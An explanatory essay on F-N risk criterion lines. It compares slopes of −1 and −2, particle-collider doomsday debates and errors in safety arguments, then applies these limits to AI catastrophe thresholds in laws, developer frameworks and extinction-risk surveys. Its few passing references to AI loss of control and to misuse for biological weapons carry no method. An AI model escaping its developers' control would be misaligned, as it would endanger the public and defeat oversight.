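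The agency doubted that changing the slope at the ends of the line would affect many decisions about ordinary sites, because an F-N curve that crosses a line usually does so in the middle. Its scheme would keep the slope of −2 in the middle, from about five deaths to several hundred, so the unsupported value would still apply where it affects the most decisions.

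## How fast does the permitted frequency fall for very large disasters?

If we extend lines with slopes of −1 and −2 from the British anchor point at 50 deaths to 8 billion deaths, about the world's population, the −2 line ends up 160 million times lower than the −1 line. Regulators never meant their lines to reach that far, and probably no one could calculate such small frequencies accurately enough to show that a hazard meets the limit.

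### Extending the lines

A line with a slope of −α through an anchor point at N0 deaths and frequency F0 permits

F(N) = F0 × (N0/N)^α

If a second line through the same point has a steeper slope of −β, it is lower at N deaths by a factor of

(N/N0)^(β − α)

At 1,000 deaths, which is 20 times the death toll at the British anchor point, a slope of −2 is therefore 20 times stricter than a slope of −1. At a million deaths, it is 20,000 times stricter. The table gives the permitted yearly frequency on three lines through the British point and on the Dutch line, which starts from 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) a year.

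| Deaths N | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −1.5 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

The same limits are easier to picture as the average number of years between accidents:

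| Deaths N | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −1.5 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 450,000 | 2 million | 1 billion |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 450 million | 20 billion | 10 trillion |
| 1 million | 100 million | 14 billion | 2 trillion | 1 quadrillion |
| 8 billion | 800 billion | 10 quadrillion | 130 quintillion | 64 sextillion |

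The −1.5 line permits an accident that kills a million people about once every 14 billion years, which is roughly the age of the universe. The −2 line through the British point permits accidents that kill everyone so rarely that such accidents would add only one expected death every 16 billion years.

The effect of a small difference in slope also grows with the number of deaths. Choosing a slope of −1.1 instead of −1 would lower the limit by about a quarter at 1,000 deaths, which few plant operators would notice given the other uncertainties in a risk assessment. At 8 billion deaths, the limit would be 6.6 times lower.

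### Moving the anchor point

Moving the British anchor from 50 deaths back to Canvey Island's 1,500, at the same frequency, would raise every limit 30 times at a slope of −1 and 900 times at −2. For very large disasters, the average number of years between accidents would change as follows:

| Slope | 1 million deaths, anchor at 50 | 1 million deaths, anchor at 1,500 | 8 billion deaths, anchor at 50 | 8 billion deaths, anchor at 1,500 |
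|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 million | 3.3 million | 800 billion | 27 billion |
| −1.5 | 14 billion | 86 million | 10 quadrillion | 62 trillion |
| −2 | 2 trillion | 2.2 billion | 130 quintillion | 140 quadrillion |

The line with a slope of −2 through 1,500 deaths permits an accident with 1,000 deaths once every 2,200 years, while the British line, with a slope of −1, permits one every 100,000 years. The −2 line is stricter only above 45,000 deaths, more than any industrial accident has killed.

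### Where the lines stop

The anchors in earlier sections range from 10 deaths for the Dutch line to 1,500 for Canvey. The world's population is about 5 million times the highest anchor. Regulators had little reason to ask how a limit should change above a few thousand deaths, because a plant cannot kill many more people than live and work near it.

Some regulators stop their lines at a cut-off. On the Hong Kong Planning Department's chart, the upper line drops vertically at 1,000 deaths to a frequency of once in a billion years, so an accident with 1,001 deaths must be about 1,000 times rarer than one with 1,000.

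*A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) explains that the government wanted to keep hazardous sites away from populated areas in a very dense city. It describes frequencies below 1 in a billion years as "effectively non-credible". If we read that as a general rule, it is stricter than an extended −1 line between 1,000 and a million deaths and more lenient above a million. For an accident that killed everyone on Earth, a frequency of 1 in a billion years would mean 8 expected deaths a year, 8,000 times what the extended line permits. The chart ends at 10,000 deaths.

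A rule of this kind depends on who decides that an accident is too unlikely to count. Hung and Lee describe a dispute about a fuel depot for Hong Kong's airport. The assessors identified an accident in which a storage tank would lose all its fuel almost at once, but they judged it extremely unlikely and did not calculate its risk. The owner of a nearby steel mill went to court and lost twice before the Court of Final Appeal ruled in its favour in 2006 and quashed the depot's environmental permit.

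### A limit for destroying the Earth

Physicists have had to ask how unlikely a disaster that destroys the Earth should be. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create dangerous strangelets, hypothetical particles that would turn ordinary matter into more strangelets until they had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist and astronomers would see more exploding stars.

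Arnon Dar and two colleagues used evidence from stars to calculate that the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million. A committee appointed by the laboratory derived several limits from the Moon's survival. One was only about 1 in 10,000, which the committee thought left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which first appeared in 2000, objected that even these small probabilities implied many expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive, 1 in 50 million means up to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 10,000 means up to 600,000. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. For anyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.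 Someone who accepted Keeney's fairness conditions could disagree, because a danger that everyone shares equally may then be better than 120 certain deaths.

The physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk, and Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. The criticism was that the limits alone did not show that the experiment was safe.

Kent derived a limit for a disaster that kills 6 billion people from British guidance on radioactive waste, under which operators should keep reducing a risk until it is below 1 in a million a year. Kent estimated that the accidents the guidance covers would typically kill about five people. Scaling the limit in inverse proportion to the number of deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for 6 billion deaths. This corresponds to a line with a slope of −1 and a C of 0.000005, which is 2,000 times lower than the British line for chemical sites. The result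 depends heavily on the estimate of five deaths, because the most exposed group, which the guidance is meant to protect, may be anything from a few people to a few hundred. With 200 deaths, the limit would be 40 times higher.

Kent also considered people who would never be born. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years at roughly its present size, destroying the Earth would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² a year. A line based only on the people alive today would need a slope of about −1.8 to reach that limit from the same starting point. But no slope captures the reasoning, because future generations are lost only if nobody survives, whereas a criterion line sets almost the same limit for killing 99.9% of humanity as for killing all of it.

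### The replies

The laboratory's committee withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent's criticism. In the revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues declined to say what probability would be acceptable or to weigh it against the severity of the outcome. They relied instead on the physical argument that a strangelet could be dangerous only if four conditions held, including a negative electric charge, and they considered each condition unlikely. They conceded that under worst-case assumptions no limit based purely on observation was fully satisfactory. Kent had deliberately left the theoretical case aside and thought that relying on it might be defensible, so the two sides never argued about what limit would be low enough.

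Kent quotes Alvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, as calling it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But a regulator who uses a slope of −1 also multiplies frequency by deaths for any site with a single possible accident.

*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) responds to the judge Richard Posner, who had raised worries about a disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Kapusta contrasts the collider with a lottery, which somebody eventually wins. RHIC might never destroy the Earth however long it ran, because the probability given for the disaster is an upper limit on the chance that the laws of nature allow it at all.

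The vertical axis of a criterion line shows a yearly frequency. For a gas tank, 1 in a million a year means roughly one accident a year among a million such tanks. For RHIC, a particle collider, the number expresses how sure physicists are about a fact of nature, and it need not add up from year to year. The expected deaths from switching the machine on are the same under either reading, so the distinction does not make the limits more reassuring. Kapusta did not believe that colliders would end the world but admitted that it was impossible to prove they would not.

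Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a different standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. This limit is 800 times higher than the frequency the British −1 line permits at 8 billion deaths. Dar's limit, at 2 in a billion a year, would narrowly fail the test. Kent saw no reason why an unavoidable risk should justify adding an avoidable one, and pointed out that nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes.

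Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) compares these standards with those American agencies apply to private companies. Regulators of chemicals and medicines frequently act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy, which funds RHIC, went ahead even though one model showed only that the risk of killing everyone was below 1 in 10,000. Johnson, a legal scholar, wants courts to review such decisions because agencies tend to misjudge the risks of their own research.

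### When the calculation may be wrong

Even if society agreed on a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, an analyst would still have to show that a hazard met it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a black-hole disaster. That is 10¹⁷ times lower than even the Dutch limit for killing everyone. But the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

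Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means that the argument is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X|A). In their example, the report puts the catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so its chance of being flawed is only one in a thousand, and even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

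A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite having every reason to be careful. A calculation can also be correct but rest on a bad model. In 1954 American physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Sometimes the theory is wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

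Dar's argument about RHIC has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the limit of 1 in 500 million a year that it supports. Kapusta, citing Posner, gives that limit as 1 in 5 million a year, 100 times higher.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can observe only a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk of catastrophe below 1 in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held and the risk looked smaller than before. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X|¬A), matters as much as the probability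 of a flaw, and is much harder to estimate.

Errors can go either way, so Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument should not, in general, raise the estimate. But when a report gives one in a billion, almost any other answer is higher, so averaging over the possible answers raises the estimate. They also allow for error in their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

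By this argument, analysts cannot show that accidents above a certain size meet a criterion line. Suppose that possible errors keep every estimate at or above one in a million a year, as in the example. On the −1 line through the British point, an analyst could then show compliance only for accidents with up to 10,000 deaths. The limit is about 700 deaths on the −2 line and 31 on the Dutch line. These limits are less strict for chemical plants, because engineers can check their methods against records of smaller, more common accidents. No such records exist for an event that kills millions in a way that has never happened before.

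Adding an independent safety argument can lower the estimate. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the example's estimate falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The LHC's safety study used three arguments about black holes. The first was that they would evaporate almost immediately. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. The third was that if they were stable and neutral, any that were dangerous to the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments but wanted further work, because all three could rely on the same mistaken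 theory.

A second independent argument helps less on a steeper line. If it cuts the estimated frequency a thousandfold, the largest accident that an analyst could show to be compliant rises from 10,000 deaths to 10 million on the −1 line, but only from about 700 to about 22,000 on the −2 line.

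## What would each slope permit for an AI event that kills thousands or millions?

AI developers and lawmakers have specified how many deaths would make an AI event a catastrophe, but not how often such an event would be tolerable. On lines through the British anchor point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, an AI event that kills a million people is tolerable at most once every 100 million years at a slope of −1 and once every 2 trillion years at −2. Most published estimates of the danger are so far above both limits that the slope makes no difference. The slope does matter for events that kill thousands, and for people who think a larger disaster is very unlikely.

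### Thresholds for AI risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit for the most capable AI models. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. A capability threshold is something dangerous that a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and an F-N criterion line is one example. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled, because they refer to the harm itself, but think nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on the estimates. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

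They mention the slope of a line once, as a way to express aversion to large accidents, and give the Dutch nuclear rule, with its slope of −2, as an example. They write that the acceptable probability then falls exponentially with the number of deaths instead of linearly, but the linear rule and the Dutch rule are both power laws. Under the Dutch rule, going from 10 deaths to 20 divides the permitted frequency by 4, and the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion a year. If the fall were exponential, every further 10 deaths would divide the limit by 4 again, and by 1,000 deaths it would be below 10⁻⁶⁴.

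Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Doing the same for AI would leave a wide range of limits to choose from. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, they cite an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the British transport of dangerous goods and 1 in a billion a year for Swiss industrial sites. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times lower because its steeper slope reduces it by a factor of 1,000 and its lower constant C by a factor of 100.

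Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want AI risk tolerances to be expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. That is a limit on expected harm, so for a hazard with one possible outcome it amounts to a slope of −1. Until severity can be quantified, they would accept a tolerance stated as the probability of a described event, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only an illustration, but it is 500 times the frequency HSE would tolerate for an industrial accident with 50 deaths. They think regulators should set the real figure through a democratic process.

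### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that none expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Two did so in part, by naming a death toll. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, but it had no tolerance for losing control of a model.

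Newer documents follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) lists capabilities and recommends a safety standard for each. For models that could help novices make known biological weapons, it recommends that developers argue convincingly that small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not put a number on "significantly". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

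OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closer to a criterion line. It says OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not give those levels as numbers. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was revising that framework in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used capability as the test. It rated the Astra model Critical because Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating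 does not depend on how often such attacks would happen or how many people they would kill.

This vagueness is a common complaint. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" describe the right concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

Some developers also measure marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes, instead of total risk. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards by what competitors do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. For example, if each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, total risk is 6.7 times as high after 20 models. A criterion line would reveal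 this increase because it limits total risk.

Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers do. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if only the careful ones paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A limit for the whole industry would fit that argument better than a limit for each company.

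### Death tolls in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's governance framework, written to comply with the act, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. By the time the governor signed it that December, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

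Both laws set a number of casualties (N) but no frequency (F). California's number happens to be almost the same as the one in the British anchor, which HSE paired with a frequency. The table shows how often the two lines through that anchor would permit the death tolls that lawmakers and developers have chosen. In the table, every casualty counts as a death and "thousands" means 2,000. Anthropic's standard for the worst biological weapons is an event comparable to COVID-19, which is entered as the roughly 7 million deaths that countries reported.

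| Definition | Deaths | Permitted yearly frequency, slope −1 | Permitted yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| xAI, misuse | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| OpenAI, severe harm | 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | 7 million | 1 in 700 million | 1 in 98 trillion |

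The choice of slope hardly matters at the legal thresholds. But a legislature that added a frequency to its definition would still have to choose a slope to cover larger disasters, because a single death threshold and frequency would treat an event with 60 deaths and one with 6 million alike.

The laws also depend heavily on what companies write. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but this doesn't enforce a frequency limit unless the framework contains one. The EU's code of practice goes a little further by asking developers to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues. It lets them express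 risk as ranges of probability and damage, but also as labels such as "moderate".

### Published estimates as yearly frequencies

To compare an estimate with a criterion line, we need a yearly frequency and a death toll, and published estimates rarely give both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean probability of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability p satisfies

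(1 − p)^100 = 1 − 0.144

so p is about 0.00155, or 1 in 640.

Other estimates have no time limit, so we have to assume one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in the same survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a catastrophic outcome, and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question, but these are not independent evidence because the models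 learned from text in which people discuss such estimates.

| Estimate | Probability | Yearly, if spread over 100 years | Yearly, if spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 1 in 1,950 | 1 in 390 |
| Language models | 10% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 190 |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 1 in 570 | 1 in 110 |
| Bengio | 20% | 1 in 450 | 1 in 90 |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 1 in 950 to 1 in 350 | 1 in 190 to 1 in 70 |

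Every yearly figure in this table is higher than 1 in 5,000, the frequency HSE would tolerate for 50 deaths. So no downward-sloping line through the British anchor would permit these risks. Even a flat line, which would treat the death of everyone on Earth like the death of 50 people, would not permit them.

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year for an event that kills a million people also exceeds the limit on either slope. It implies 1,000 expected deaths a year, whereas the British −1 line permits 0.01 for a hazard with a single possible outcome. The estimate is 100,000 times the −1 limit and 2 billion times the −2 limit. It would still be far too high if the anchor were moved to Canvey Island's 1,500 casualties, because the −1 line through that point permits only 1 in 3.3 million a year.

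One weakness of these conversions is that the survey question includes disempowerment, in which few people might die, and "catastrophic" could mean many things. But F counts events with N or more deaths, so any chance of extinction counts toward the frequency for a million deaths. If only 1% of the median researcher's 5% probability involved a million deaths or more, and we spread it over 1,000 years, the frequency would be 1 in 2 million a year. That is still 50 times the −1 limit and a million times the −2 limit.

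A danger to everyone also has to meet the limit on individual risk, which has no slope. If there is a 1 in 640 chance per year that everyone dies, each person's risk is about 16 times HSE's maximum of 1 in 10,000 for the public. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a million deaths, spread evenly over the world's population, each person's risk is about 1 in 8 million. The individual limit would allow that risk, so only a societal limit rules it out.

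Some people put the danger far lower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. For someone who thinks AI has a 1 in a billion chance per year of killing a million people, the risk is a tenth of the −1 limit but 2,000 times the −2 limit. The choice of slope therefore matters mostly to people who already think the risk is tiny.

### Where the slope changes the verdict

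The lines disagree more often about events with thousands of deaths. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose new system adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If this means an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and one acquisition in 100 leads to a deadly attack, the system adds 1 in a million a year to the frequency of attacks. The next table shows this added frequency divided by the limit on each British line. The system fails any line where the result is above 1.

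| Deaths in the attack | Share of the limit, slope −1 | Share of the limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 100 | 2 million |

The result depends on the slope if the attack would kill between about 700 and 10,000 people. If one acquisition in ten led to an attack, the range would be about 220 to 1,000. Neither ratio comes from data, and an analyst unsure of either by a factor of ten could not tell which result applied.

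The example also applies the whole line to one company's system. Applying the line to each developer separately permits more risk in total than applying it to the whole industry. If twelve developers were each exactly at the −1 limit, their combined frequency would be 12 times what the line permits. Koessler and colleagues argue that, in general, a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

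At least one proposed limit for AI implies a slope shallower than −1. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that we accept a 1 in a million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction from AI, like the risk from an asteroid. Russell contrasts this with the risk of about 1 in 10 that some chief executives acknowledge. If his figure for extinction is also yearly, it corresponds to 80 expected deaths a year and is 8,000 times the frequency that the British −1 line permits. A straight line from the British anchor to Russell's figure has a slope of about −0.5. His limit is far below the risk that some executives acknowledge, but a risk-neutral regulator would still find it too lax.

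### Does a line for accidents suit AI?

HSE warned that its criterion might not suit very different hazards, and AI differs from a chemical plant in at least four ways.

Gas tanks of a given design fail at a fairly steady rate. An AI model may be in use for only months before a more capable one replaces it, so last year's frequency is a poor guide to next year's. The conversions above assume a constant yearly risk only to simplify the arithmetic. Some of the probability may not be a frequency. Someone who puts extinction at 5% may mean that there is a 5% chance that controlling very capable AI is too hard for us, which is closer to the physicists' doubt about strangelets than to a gas tank's failure rate. The choice of time period is also a problem. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on harm within 12 months would suit companies' planning but would miss a weapon that takes several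 years to develop.

Data are also scarce. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases rely on voluntary reports and overrepresent events that attract attention, and that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control. Records of small accidents help chemical engineers but may be less useful for AI. If small AI accidents have different causes from large ones, a good record on small accidents would not show that large ones are unlikely.

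Deliberate misuse differs from equipment failure because attackers look for a weaker safeguard when one is improved. The frequency of attacks depends on how many people want to cause mass deaths and how capable they are. Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold much of this information, while companies know what their models can do, so neither can draw the F-N curve alone. Terrorism insurers and security agencies do estimate the chance of attacks, so a frequency for misuse is still meaningful, but it rests on an estimate of other people's intentions, which can change after the analyst has finished.

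The fourth difference is shared causes. For example, suppose that 1,000 industrial sites use copies of one AI system, and that at each site it has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 10 people. The expected deaths are 0.1 a year whether or not the failures are linked, but the F-N curves are very different:

| Failures | Deaths per event | Yearly frequency | Multiple of the limit, slope −1 | Multiple of the limit, slope −2 |
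|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 2 |
| All caused by one shared flaw | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

Each site on its own easily passes both lines, but together the sites exceed both. The result under the −1 line is the same whether the sites fail separately or all at once, so only the steeper line penalises the shared flaw. A regulator who worries about many users depending on a few models therefore has a reason to prefer a steeper slope or to limit shared dependence directly.

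### Reasons to draw a line anyway

Companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they say how much. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. Expressing limits in a common unit also lets companies compare dangers. A company whose biological threshold permits 1,000 deaths once in 10,000 years and whose cyber threshold permits the same number once in 10 million years is probably spending its safety budget badly, and capability thresholds alone would not show this. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can see when a company weakens a tolerance it has made explicit.

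A numerical limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. They do not want a strict rule while estimates are this unreliable. Instead, a company that crossed a threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Who draws the line matters as much as its slope. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell asking governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public, and that they justify lower standards with an arms race and speculative existential risks. The paper draws on Chauncey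 Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Starr associated a purely automatic rule, in which the social cost of an accident is proportional to its expected direct harm, with autocratic societies. That rule is risk-neutral, as is a slope of −1, so on Starr's account an engineer who adopts that slope because it looks neutral has still made a choice on the public's behalf, though a legislature could make the same choice after a debate.

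The argument for a slope of −1 is that it gives every death the same weight, however many people die. The British review found little evidence that people want large death tolls to count extra just because they are large, and nobody has shown that AI is an exception. Mistakes about the size of a disaster also change the limit less at −1 than at −2. If an analyst expects an attack to kill 10,000 people and it would kill 100,000, the permitted frequency is too high by a factor of 10 at −1 and 100 at −2. This matters for AI events because their death tolls are among the least certain numbers in the calculation.

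Supporters of a steeper line can reply that an event killing millions would cause far more harm beyond the deaths themselves, since governments and supply chains might also fail. Koessler and colleagues think the safety margin should be larger where harm is more consequential and irreversible. Stelling and colleagues observe that other industries became safer by learning from their accidents, and that an irreversible or global disaster would remove the chance to learn. Many small accidents are therefore preferable to one large accident with the same total deaths, because people can learn from the small ones. These are good reasons for a slope steeper than −1, but they don't support −2 specifically.

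### Neither limit can be demonstrated

Suppose ten groups a year try to use an AI model to make a weapon that would kill 1,000 people. The −1 line's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would require each attempt to have less than a 1 in a million chance of success. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 3 million test attempts with no successes. The −2 line would require about 60 million.

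Testing each stage of an attack separately reduces the number of trials needed. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea through acquiring, growing and formulating the agent to releasing it, mainly to make it harder for a company to get the answer it wants. With five independent stages, a 1 in 16 chance of success at each gives about 1 in a million overall, and roughly 50 failed trials per stage could support that. The limit from the −2 line is about twenty times lower, but it requires a 1 in 29 chance at each stage and roughly 90 failed trials, less than twice as many.

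But multiplying the chances is valid only if the stages are independent, and one capable model may help with all of them. A group that gets through the first stage is also probably more skilled than average. If its chance at each remaining stage is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 16, the overall chance is 1 in 256, about 4,000 times the −1 limit.

The earlier argument about errors in the calculation is stronger for AI. It was optimistic to suppose that doubt about a particle collider's safety case could fall to one in a million a year. Even 1 in 10,000 a year may be optimistic for AI, because much of the evidence is expert judgement. At that level of doubt, an analyst could show compliance only for events with up to 100 deaths on the −1 line and about 70 on the −2 line, which is barely above California's death threshold for a catastrophic event.
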